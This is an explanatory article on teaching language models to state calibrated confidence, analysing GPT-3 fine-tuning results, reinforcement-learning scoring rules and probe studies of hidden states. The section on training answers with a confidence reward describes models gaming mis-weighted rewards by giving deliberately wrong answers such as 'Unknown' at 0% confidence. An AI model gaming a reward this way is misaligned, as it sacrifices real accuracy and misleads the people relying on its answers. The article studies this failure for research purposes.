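Lin and colleagues regarded their supervised method as less principled and flexible than reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that received the highest rewards. They chose supervised training because it was easier to carry out with OpenAI's tools and because it was an interesting test of whether the confidence would carry over to new questions.

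Reinforcement learning removes the need for a target percentage. The model states a confidence, a program checks the answer, and a scoring rule converts the two into a reward. Suppose an answer has a chance *q* of being correct and the model states *p*. The Brier penalty is $(1-p)^2$ if the answer is correct and $p^2$ if it is not, so the average penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

Multiplying this out gives $q - 2pq + qp^2 + p^2 - qp^2$. The two $qp^2$ terms cancel, leaving

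$$p^2 - 2pq + q = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

This is the expected Brier score given earlier, which is smallest when *p* = *q*, so an honest statement earns the best average reward.

The penalty has to be squared. If it were the plain distance between *p* and the outcome, its average would be $q(1-p) + (1-q)p$, or $q + p(1-2q)$. Whenever *q* is above one half, this average falls as *p* rises, so the model would do best to state 100%. It would end up at the same extremes as with right-or-wrong labels.

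Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, trained Llama 3 8B with the logarithmic score. This is the log loss used above for BlenderBot's calibrator with its sign reversed, so higher is better. The model stated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers kept the corresponding probabilities slightly above 0 and below 1 because the logarithm of zero is infinite. Like Lin and colleagues, they treated each answer as fixed and trained only the confidence.

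On TriviaQA, calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. Before training, the model had mostly stated a confidence of 8 or above. A supervised classifier that read the model's hidden states had a similar calibration error, 0.019, but a lower AUROC, 0.82, so the reward's advantage on familiar questions was in separating right answers from wrong ones.

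The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On medical exam questions, training on TriviaQA reduced the model's calibration error from 0.448 to 0.115. On a test of common sense, calibration error did not improve (0.282 before training and 0.293 after), though AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

### When the answers are trained too

Developers often want reinforcement learning to improve the answers as well as the stated confidence, but a pure scoring rule can reward wrong answers as highly as right ones. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, the smallest possible average penalty is $q(1-q)$, which is zero both when the answer is certain to be right and when it is certain to be wrong. A model can therefore earn a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

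Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solved this by adding one point for a correct answer. The average reward then becomes

$$q - \left[(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)\right] = q^2 - (p-q)^2$$

Stating *p* = *q* is still best, and it now scores $q^2$, which grows as the answer becomes more likely to be right. The model therefore does best when it gives the answer it thinks is most likely to be right and states its actual confidence in that answer.

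Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested what happens when the balance is wrong. They removed some of the source material from HotpotQA, then trained a small Qwen model on it with different rewards. The table gives the accuracy of the model's answers after training.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
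|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty changes the best average reward to $q(2q-1)$, where *q* is the chance of answering correctly. This is negative when *q* is below one half, so on such questions a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores zero, does better than an honest attempt. With the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%. The drop in accuracy fits this account, since the models lost the largest share of their correct answers on hard questions. Some models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

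The damage also varied between sets of mathematics problems. The double Brier penalty barely changed accuracy on one set but reduced it to nearly zero on another. Tan and colleagues do not establish what determines whether a model learns the trick.

Damani and colleagues obtained good calibration with the balanced reward and lost almost no accuracy. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B for correctness only and another with the Brier term added. On HotpotQA, the copy trained only for correctness had a calibration error of 0.37 and an accuracy of 63.0%, while the copy trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%. On mathematics, the calibration errors were 0.26 and 0.10, at nearly equal accuracy.

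Damani and colleagues also tested the HotpotQA models on six unfamiliar question sets. Training for correctness alone raised the calibration error on these sets from 0.40 to 0.46, while training with the combined reward lowered it to 0.21. An average gap of 21 percentage points is still large, and they acknowledge that calibration on unfamiliar subjects often remains poor.

### Why supervised training still comes first

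Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to mathematics problems from three recent open-weight models. Each model stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses, and high values were just as common when the answers were wrong.

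They proved that the effect of a training step on any confidence value is at most proportional to the model's probability of writing that value. If a model writes "30%" once in a thousand responses, training barely makes "30%" more likely, however well it would score. In practice, the model moves between a few high numbers that it already writes often. A Qwen3-8B model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward was 39.1% less accurate on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

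*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes the same bunching and attributes it to writing the confidence as text. Once a model has picked a number, training cannot calculate how a slightly different number would have changed the score, so it must rely on the reward alone. The paper's solution is to read the confidence out of the model in a form that training can adjust directly.

Wang and colleagues kept the written number and added a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, to get the model used to the whole scale. Their labels resemble those for GPT-3 but avoid much of the defect. They sampled 50 responses to each question and gave each response a target halfway between the question's success rate and that response's outcome, which is 100% if correct and 0% if incorrect. If 20 of the 50 are correct, the success rate is 40%, so correct responses get 70% and incorrect ones get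 20%. The targets still average 40%, but they now distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones to the same question.

They then selected equal numbers of examples for every target value. The model learned to state its confidence from all of these examples, but learned reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it would not learn to repeat its own mistakes.

This preparation improved calibration and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. With Damani and colleagues' reward, calibration error fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. The supervised stage was less useful alone. On general questions, it reduced the untrained model's calibration error from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC dropped from 0.66 to 0.61, so the model had become less overconfident without getting better at spotting its own mistakes.

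Supervised preparation can also reduce accuracy. Damani and colleagues tried a short version on 500 mathematics examples, with discussions of uncertainty written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1. This gave their best calibration, but accuracy on unfamiliar subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without it. Wang and colleagues saw average accuracy rise slightly, perhaps partly because they used the model's own responses throughout, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

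### Confidence labels that changed the reasoning

GPT-3 wrote its arithmetic answers without showing any working, and Lin and colleagues held those answers fixed, so their experiment could not show whether learning to state confidence changes how a model solves problems. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that it can in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*.

The researchers used two small models that reason step by step before answering, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. For each question in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, they sampled ten solutions and used the share that were correct as the confidence label. They trained the models only on the confidence written after each answer, with no examples of good reasoning and no reward for correct answers.

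After training, Llama checked its own work in about 20% of its responses, for example by recalculating a result, compared with under 1.5% before. It did this mainly in responses with low confidence, which were also much longer. Calibration error on GSM8K fell from 0.207 to 0.057, and accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%. On MATH-500, a harder set that the model had not trained on, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 56.6%. Qwen gained only 1.4 percentage points on that set.

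Jang and colleagues repeated the training with random confidence labels to test whether the content of the labels mattered. Compared with training on the real labels, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K was 2.1 points lower, which removed most of the gain, and its responses were about 49 tokens shorter. When the model had to state its confidence before reasoning, its accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. The drop was largest when nothing in the training kept the reasoning close to its original form.

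## How well GPT-3's stated confidence held on new kinds of arithmetic

After fine-tuning GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction, Lin and colleagues tested it on Multi-answer and Multiply-divide questions without further training. A model that had only memorized how often it succeeds at each type of training question would have little basis for estimating its chance of being right on these new types.

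The test sets differ from the training set, Add-subtract, in difficulty and content. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy on Add-subtract sub-tasks was most often close to zero, so a large share of the training labels were very low. The Multi-answer test questions are much easier, so well-calibrated confidence on them would be high.

The content changed less. The test sets add new concepts such as primes, but their questions are still one-line arithmetic problems, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that "the content and format of questions did not shift much". In a talk about the paper, they listed bigger distribution shifts as future work. Multi-answer is also narrow, since its only tasks are to name a smaller number, a larger number, a prime, a square, a multiple, or two numbers with a given sum.

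### The scores

The table compares both versions of GPT-3's stated confidence with three alternatives: the answer logit from GPT-3 before fine-tuning, the indirect logit, and a constant baseline (the single probability that scores best on Add-subtract). Lin and colleagues multiply all scores by 100, so a model that always gave a probability of 50% would have a Brier score of 25.

| Method | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
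|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant baseline | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Stated confidence, numbers | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Stated confidence, words | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Answer logit | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Indirect logit | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |

The number version was easily the best method on Multi-answer. On Multiply-divide it had the worst Brier score of the five methods, slightly worse than the constant's, and its calibration error was more than twice the constant's. The answer logit came last on Multi-answer, as one would expect if GPT-3 spreads its probability over many right answers. This problem disappears on Multiply-divide, where each question has only one right answer. There the answer logit, which uses GPT-3's probabilities with no extra training, beat every method Lin and colleagues had trained.

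The word version did worse than the number version on Multi-answer and better on Multiply-divide. It was also the only method to beat the constant's Brier score by a clear margin on both sets. Lin and colleagues concluded that words and numbers perform similarly, partly because both versions tended to do well or badly on the same Multiply-divide sub-tasks. But the gaps between them, 7 points on Multi-answer and nearly 3 on Multiply-divide, are large compared with most of the differences in the table. The published scores have no error bars, so it is unclear how much these results would change if the researchers repeated the training.

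The word version's limit of five confidence levels explains only part of the gap. Lin and colleagues also scored a weighted average of the model's five most probable confidence tokens, which lets the word version express values between those levels. This improved its Brier score on Multi-answer from 29.0 to 26.0, still much worse than the number version's 21.5 by the same method. On Multiply-divide, the word version stayed at 12.7 and the number version improved only to 15.0.

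When Lin, Hilton and Evans presented the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader was puzzled that fine-tuning helped more on Multi-answer than on Multiply-divide. The reader had expected the opposite, because a model could estimate a multiplication's difficulty from the number of digits. The baseline scores may explain the result.

### What the gain on Multi-answer consists of

Lin and colleagues did not publish GPT-3's average accuracy on each question set, but it can be reconstructed from the constant baseline. By the formula given earlier, a predictor that gives every question the probability *c* has a Brier score of $(a-c)^2 + a(1-a)$, where *a* is the share of correct answers. Its calibration error is simply the distance between *a* and *c*. Subtracting the square of the calibration error from the Brier score therefore leaves $a(1-a)$. For Multi-answer, with the scores written as fractions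 of 1,

$$a(1-a) = 0.341 - 0.311^2 \approx 0.244$$

This gives an accuracy of either 57.6% or 42.4%. For Multiply-divide, the same calculation gives 0.146 and an accuracy of 17.7%. (The other solution, 82.3%, is impossible because GPT-3 did worse there than on the training questions.)

The best constant for the Brier score is the average accuracy on the training set, Add-subtract. The Multiply-divide figures imply that this is 17.7 + 8.5, or about 26%. The Multi-answer figures imply the same if accuracy there is 57.6%, since 57.6 − 31.1 is also about 26%, while the alternative of 42.4% would imply a training accuracy of 11%. So GPT-3 was right about 26% of the time on Add-subtract, 58% on Multi-answer and 18% on Multiply-divide. These are averages over questions, so they differ from the medians of 21% and 65% that Lin and colleagues give for Add-subtract and Multi-answer.

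Always stating 57.6% confidence would have scored 24.4 on Multi-answer, 9.7 points better than the baseline's 34.1. Nobody could have chosen that constant without first grading the answers, but it shows how well a predictor could do without distinguishing between questions. The number version improved on the baseline by 12.1 points.

The number version's average confidence did not exactly match its average accuracy, so its gain needs a finer breakdown. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) describes a standard way to split a Brier score into two parts. One is the squared difference between average confidence and average accuracy, and the other depends on how well the individual probabilities follow the outcomes.

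For the number version, the difference between the averages can't exceed the calibration error of 16.4 percentage points, so the first part is at most 2.7 points. For the constant, the first part is 9.7 points. A better overall level of confidence therefore accounts for 7.0 to 9.7 points of the 12.1-point gain, or 58% to 80%. The remaining 2.4 to 5.1 points are the net benefit of giving different questions different percentages.

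Lin and colleagues describe GPT-3 as underconfident on Multi-answer. If its confidence was too low in every bin, its average confidence was about 41%, and the split is 7.0 points for the overall level of confidence and 5.1 for the differences between questions. The average would then have moved about halfway from the 26% that suited the training questions to the 58% that suited these. This is still evidence of generalization, because GPT-3 had no labels for the new questions, but much of it is a general increase in confidence rather than an ability to pick out the right answers.

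On multiply-divide, a method could gain very little by adjusting only its overall level of confidence. Lin and colleagues point out that accuracy there was only 8.5 points below the training average. A constant confidence set to exactly the right level would have scored 14.6, compared with the baseline's 15.3. To do much better, a method had to distinguish between questions, and the word version and both logit methods did so.

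The number version's 15.5 was worse than that ideal constant, so it fails the standard in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), under which a forecast is useful only if it beats a constant set to the true average. GPT-3 could still tell easier questions from harder ones to some extent, but the percentages it attached to them were too far off. Another split that Hebling Vieira describes starts from the ideal constant's score, adds a penalty for miscalibration and subtracts a credit for sorting answers into groups with different accuracies. A calibration error of 19.0 implies a penalty of at least 0.19², or 3.6 points. The number version scored only 0.9 points worse than the ideal constant, so its credit for sorting must have been at least 2.7 points.

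### Training on multiplication and division instead

In another experiment, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on Multiply-divide and tested it on Add-subtract and Multi-answer. The answer logit doesn't use fine-tuning, so its Multi-answer scores are the same as before.

| Method, trained on Multiply-divide | Add-subtract: Brier score | Add-subtract: calibration error | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: calibration error |
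|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant baseline | 20.1 | 8.5 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| Stated confidence, numbers | 17.0 | 9.9 | 36.3 | 40.7 |
| Stated confidence, words | 16.4 | 6.8 | 30.5 | 30.2 |
| Answer logit | 15.5 | 14.3 | 37.4 | 33.7 |
| Indirect logit | 17.3 | 15.0 | 43.9 | 49.9 |

As a check on the reconstruction, the same algebra applied to these baseline scores gives accuracies of 26% for Add-subtract, 57% for Multi-answer and 18% for the training set, in line with the earlier results.

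GPT-3's stated confidence carried over well to Add-subtract. Both versions beat a constant set to the true average for that test set, which would score 19.4. The word version's calibration error of 6.8 is the lowest that stated confidence achieved on any test set.

The results on Multi-answer were much worse. The number version's calibration error rose from 16.4 to 40.7, slightly above the constant's. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to the larger gap in difficulty. GPT-3 does badly on Multiply-divide, so labels above 50% were rare in training, but they were appropriate for most Multi-answer tasks. The researchers still say that stated confidence generalized "reasonably well" and did better than the other methods on Multi-answer. It did do better by Brier score, but by calibration error only the word version beat both the constant and the answer logit. GPT-3 was right on more than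 half of these questions, and an average gap of 41 points between its stated confidence and its accuracy is very large.

Separating error in the overall level of confidence from error in the differences between questions helps to locate the failure. The table shows this split on Multi-answer for both training sets. If each method's confidence was too low in every bin, as assumed here, the level error is the square of the calibration error.

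| Method on Multi-answer | Training set | Brier score | Due to the overall level | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Add-subtract | 22.0 | 2.7 | 19.3 |
| Numbers | Multiply-divide | 36.3 | 16.6 | 19.7 |
| Indirect logit | Add-subtract | 33.7 | 14.7 | 19.0 |
| Indirect logit | Multiply-divide | 43.9 | 24.9 | 19.0 |
| Constant baseline | Add-subtract | 34.1 | 9.7 | 24.4 |
| Constant baseline | Multiply-divide | 40.1 | 15.6 | 24.5 |

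The assumption is plausible for these methods, because Lin and colleagues describe stated confidence as underconfident on Multi-answer and the logit methods as very underconfident. On this reading, the choice of training set changed the number version's overall level of confidence but hardly affected how well it distinguished between questions. After training on Multiply-divide, GPT-3 would have stated an average confidence of about 17% on Multi-answer, almost exactly its accuracy on the training questions, so it would not have shown the increase in confidence that produced most of the gain in the main experiment.

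In the main experiment, the number version beat the indirect logit on Multi-answer by nearly 12 points, but their remainders in the table are almost equal. The indirect logit seems to have been about as good at distinguishing between questions, and to have lost because its probabilities were far too low. Lin and colleagues suggest that it overfitted, since the check they used to decide when to stop training the verbal version was not available for it.

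### Repeating percentages from the training set

Lin and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned GPT-3 would state a percentage such as 96% only if that exact percentage had been a label in training. They inferred this from the uneven shape of the model's calibration curves and did not test it separately.

If they were right, a shortage of high labels would make it harder for the model to express high confidence on easier questions. This might help explain why the word version did better than the number version on Multi-answer after training on Multiply-divide, since each word covers a range of 20 percentage points and the word version therefore needs fewer different labels. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the number version did better after training on Add-subtract.

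A later experiment found that a newer model also used few distinct confidence values. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence. They sampled ten answers to each question, measured how often the most common answer appeared, and used the typical accuracy of answers with that level of agreement as the training label. Ten samples allow only 11 levels of agreement, so the labels took few values. The model fine-tuned on these labels used 12 different confidence values on TriviaQA, compared with 81 when a little random noise was added to the labels.

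The wider range barely affected performance. Steyvers and colleagues tested this only on familiar kinds of question, where AUROC was 0.76 with the noise and 0.77 without it, and calibration error was 0.04 with it and 0.05 without it. So repeating a few percentages need not do much harm when they cover the range the questions require. These results do not show what happens when needed percentages are missing from training, as many were for GPT-3.

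### The paper's claims and its scores

Lin and colleagues write in their abstract that GPT-3's confidence levels "map to probabilities that are well calibrated" and that the model "remains moderately calibrated under distribution shift". Their evidence for good calibration is a curve for the Add-subtract training set, where they found calibration much better than on the test sets. Their tables give scores only for other kinds of question.

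"Moderately calibrated" is a fair description of GPT-3's stated confidence in the main experiment, where calibration errors ranged from 10.6 to 24.0 points. It does not fit the version that gave confidence as a number when it was trained on Multiply-divide and tested on Multi-answer. The description is also little help in judging whether stated confidence was better than a simple alternative. On Multiply-divide, a constant confidence level had a lower calibration error than either version of stated confidence.

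Lin and colleagues also say that their model outperformed "a fairly strong baseline". The constant was a strong baseline on Multiply-divide, but the number version did not beat it there. The number version easily beat it on Multi-answer, where the constant was weak because it came from much harder questions. Lin and colleagues also say that all the methods were better calibrated on Multiply-divide than on Multi-answer. This is true of the word version and the two logit methods, but the number version's calibration error was higher on Multiply-divide.

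The scores do support the narrower claim that fine-tuning GPT-3 on one group of arithmetic tasks gave it a stated confidence that remained informative on others, sometimes with roughly the right overall level. In a comment on LessWrong, a member of the Lin et al. team guessed that training on simple mathematics would not improve a model's forecasts of real-world events. The team had not tested this.

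### Transfer in later models

Later experiments tested larger changes of subject and also found that a model's confidence could remain informative even when it was too high or too low overall. Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on a mixture of academic multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and trivia. On new questions from these three sources, calibration error fell from 0.42–0.75 before training to 0.04–0.08 after. They then tested the model on three unfamiliar question sets.

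| Unfamiliar questions | AUROC before training | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The model got better at telling right answers from wrong ones on all three sets, but its calibration error on TruthfulQA nearly doubled. It was trained more broadly than GPT-3, and its errors on new subjects were still around 20 percentage points.

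A large drop in accuracy hurt calibration more. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, to state their confidence before and after reasoning. On new problems of the same kind, the calibration errors of the final confidence were 0.028 and 0.022. On SimpleQA, factual questions that both models got right only about 5% of the time, the errors were 0.296 and 0.399, down from 0.720 and 0.887 before training. But the smaller model's Brier score on SimpleQA was 0.163, worse than the score of about 0.05 it would have got by always stating 5% confidence.

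Finlay and colleagues also found a trained predictor that behaved like a constant. One of the methods they compared with their own gave the 30-billion-parameter model a calibration error of 0.023 on mathematics, almost the lowest of all, but an AUROC of 0.508. The predictor's confidence closely matched the model's average accuracy but was almost useless for deciding which answers to trust. The constant's low calibration error on GPT-3's Multiply-divide questions is misleading in the same way.

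Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated why trained confidence changes on unfamiliar questions. They trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The researchers used a small trained predictor to read confidence from the models' internal activity, instead of having the models write it. They compared this confidence with accuracy and with output consistency, which is high when a model puts most of its probability on one option, even if that option is wrong.

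On arithmetic questions similar to those in training, the predictions followed accuracy closely. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, their correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on medical and general academic questions, the predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Such predictions still help on unfamiliar subjects, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one option is often right, but they fail when a model consistently chooses the same wrong option.

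If GPT-3 relied on a similar signal, Multi-answer would have caused the opposite error, because a model that splits its probability among many right answers looks uncertain. Yax and colleagues used only questions with one right answer, so their experiment does not test this.

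## Tests of what GPT-3 had learned

After GPT-3 was fine-tuned on addition and subtraction, its stated confidence remained informative on other kinds of arithmetic. Lin and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-3 might have learned to convert its answer logit, the probability it gave its own answer, into a percentage. It might have learned to use surface cues of difficulty, such as long numbers. Or it might have learned to express what it already knew about its likely mistakes from pre-training, its original training on general text. In a talk about the paper, they rejected the answer logit explanation, rejected only the surface cues they had tested, and answered "Maybe" to pre-training.

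### Copying the answer logit

When GPT-3 states its confidence, its input already contains the question and its answer, so it could in principle work out the probability it had assigned to that answer and report a matching percentage. The main evidence against this is that both versions of stated confidence had much better Brier scores than the answer logit on Multi-answer. Copying the answer logit would have produced equally poor scores.

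This rules out direct copying, but GPT-3 could also have learned to convert the logit, for example by stating 60% when the probability was 30%. Lin and colleagues report no test of this. A conversion would probably have failed on Multi-answer too, because GPT-3 would have learned it on questions with one right answer. A low probability suggests a mistake on those questions, but on Multi-answer it often just means that there are many right answers. Still, GPT-3's stated confidence was also too low on Multi-answer, as it would be if it depended partly on the logit.

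The other evidence comes from Multiply-divide, where Lin and colleagues calculated each method's Brier score on every sub-task. The scores for stated confidence correlated only moderately with those for the answer logit. However, similar Brier scores don't imply similar confidence. On a sub-task with 50% accuracy, always stating 30% and always stating 70% both score 0.29. Comparing the two confidences answer by answer would have been more informative.

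The answer logit had the best Brier score on Multiply-divide, so GPT-3's answer probabilities contained useful information that was missing from its stated confidence. GPT-3 therefore did not yet meet Lin and colleagues' definition of honesty, which requires a model to communicate everything it represents internally.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested the same explanation more directly on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model that they had not trained to state its confidence. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the model's hidden state just after the answer explained 38%. Altering that hidden state changed the stated confidence, but altering the one just before the answer had no effect. So Gemma's stated confidence was not simply a report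 of its answer probabilities either.

### Surface cues of difficulty

Lin and colleagues tested whether simple cues could explain the results by fitting a logistic regression, a statistical model that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Its features were the number of digits in the question's numbers, the operation (such as "+" or "round to the nearest 10") and the number format ("1000" or "1,000"). They fitted it on Add-subtract, using the same target percentages as for GPT-3.

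The table compares the regression with the confidence GPT-3 stated in words. It also includes a linear probe, a simple classifier that Lin and colleagues used to test the third explanation.

| Method, trained on Add-subtract | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, words | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
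| Surface cues | 29.7 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| Linear probe on embeddings | 31.2 | 30.1 | 14.0 | 14.2 |

The word version clearly beat the surface cues on Multiply-divide, but on Multi-answer its Brier score was only 0.7 points better. The comparison omits the number version. It would have done better than the word version on Multi-answer (a Brier score of 22.0) and worse on Multiply-divide (15.5), but would have beaten the surface cues on both.

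Surface cues may explain more of the Multi-answer result than these totals suggest. If the regression's confidence was too low in every bin, as assumed earlier for the other methods, its low average confidence accounts for 9.7 points of its Brier score. The remaining 20.0 points reflect how well it distinguishes between questions, with lower being better. The same remainder was 19.3 for the number version and 23.2 for the word version. On that assumption, digits, operation and format were almost as good as the number version at separating easier Multi-answer questions from harder ones, and better than the word version. GPT-3's advantage was that its overall confidence rose on this easier set.

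On Multiply-divide, the regression did worse than the constant baseline, which scored 15.3, so it was a weak comparison for GPT-3. It probably did badly because Add-subtract contains no multiplication or division. The regression could not learn a weight for "×" and may have treated 8 × 64 much like 8 + 64. GPT-3 had seen a lot of text about multiplication in pre-training and could have treated it as harder than addition. That would also be a cue of difficulty, but this regression could not have learned it.

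Lin and colleagues argue that a rule such as "long numbers mean low confidence" would not carry over reliably, because some questions with small numbers are hard. This is a good argument against a single crude rule, but it is less persuasive against the possibility that GPT-3 relied on a broad sense of which arithmetic is difficult, which it could have learned without any information about its own answers.

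### Information from pre-training

Lin and colleagues used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, to look for information that GPT-3 had before fine-tuning. They got an embedding of each question and answer from OpenAI and trained a linear probe to predict from it whether the answer was correct. The probe only takes a weighted sum of the numbers, so if it succeeds, the information must already be fairly explicit in the embedding.

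On Multiply-divide, the probe's Brier score of 14.0 was better than the scores of the surface cues and the constant baseline. It was also slightly better than the 14.6 that always predicting the true average accuracy would have scored. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, correct and incorrect Multiply-divide answers formed reasonably distinct groups. On Multi-answer, however, the probe had a worse Brier score than the surface cues.

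The embeddings came from a different GPT-3 model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to recognize texts with similar meanings. Lin and colleagues expected the original model to give similar results but did not check. Even if its results were similar, the information could be present in the model without affecting what it says. In Gemma, for example, Kumaran and colleagues found several positions where hidden states predicted whether an answer was correct, but altering them had no effect on the model's stated confidence.

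A probe may also detect something superficial, such as a question's wording. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained probes on five Qwen2.5 models to predict whether a model would answer a question inconsistently. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, the probe at the earliest informative layer did no better than a classifier that used only the words in the question. On school math problems, the probe did better in all four tests, so probes do not always depend on wording.

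Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning. They put between 1 and 50 examples from Add-subtract in the prompt, each with an answer and a confidence, followed by a test question. They drew new examples for every question because GPT-3 tended to imitate the last example when the set was fixed. Calibration was poor with few examples and began to improve at 25. With 50, it was close to that of the fine-tuned model, which had trained on about 2,700 examples.

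Add-subtract has 109 sub-tasks, so 50 examples cannot cover them all. Lin and colleagues argue that GPT-3 could hardly have learned new features that also work on other kinds of arithmetic from so few examples. More likely, it learned how to use features it already had. This is their best evidence for the role of pre-training, because it doesn't depend on a separate embedding model.

The comparison with fine-tuning was not quite equal. With examples in the prompt, Lin and colleagues took a weighted average of GPT-3's five most probable confidence tokens, whereas the fine-tuned model's main scores used only the most probable one. If GPT-3 were equally likely to write "20%" and "80%", the average would be 50%, a figure that a reader would never see. Lin and colleagues note that averaging makes more difference when there are few examples. With 50 examples, GPT-3's averaged confidence was fairly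 well calibrated, but the experiment doesn't show whether the percentages it wrote would have been.

### From calibration to honesty

In their talk, Lin and colleagues argue that if a model's stated confidence is well calibrated on diverse questions, "this is evidence the estimates are honest." They reason that a model misrepresenting its own uncertainty would be unlikely to estimate its chances of success so accurately across so many kinds of question.

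"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" notes that a model could be imitating a well-calibrated person instead of judging its own uncertainty. GPT-3 could not have copied its confidence about arithmetic from people, but it was fine-tuned on the researchers' figures for its success rate on each sub-task, which it could match by recognizing the type of question. Someone with a table of those rates could state the same percentages without looking at GPT-3's answers.

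The new question types weaken this objection, because GPT-3 had no labels to memorize for them. It needed something more general, but learning which kinds of arithmetic it tends to get wrong might have been enough. A better test would compare answers within one sub-task. If GPT-3 gets half of the questions of some type right and states higher confidence in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, it must be basing its confidence on more than the question type. The scores that Lin and colleagues published can't be used to check this, because they combine differences within sub-tasks with differences between them.

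The argument also depends on GPT-3 being well calibrated on diverse questions, but it was only moderately calibrated on the new questions, which were all short arithmetic problems.

### Accuracy and confidence inside later models

Researchers can now examine more directly whether a model's stated confidence draws on information about its accuracy. They can treat a hidden state, which is a list of thousands of numbers, as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A linear probe finds a direction in this space along which some property increases, such as the chance of being correct. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

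Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for representations of accuracy and stated confidence in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, none of which they had trained to state confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, one probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and another explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The two probes' directions had a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer.

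Two probes can find perpendicular directions even when the properties they predict are related, because the same information may be available in several directions. Miao and Ungar therefore removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy and trained a new probe to predict stated confidence from what was left. It retained 96–99% of the original probe's predictive power. When they instead removed the directions that best predicted stated confidence, the new accuracy probe retained 72–96%. The two kinds of information were mostly separate, although they overlapped somewhat in some layers.

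The researchers concluded that poor calibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". To test this, they took the accuracy probe's estimate for each question and pushed the model's hidden states along the confidence direction, far enough that its stated confidence should match the estimate. On math problems, calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

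A model's stated confidence may reflect how likely it is to stand by its answer more than how likely the answer is to be correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Each model then chose whether to give its answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

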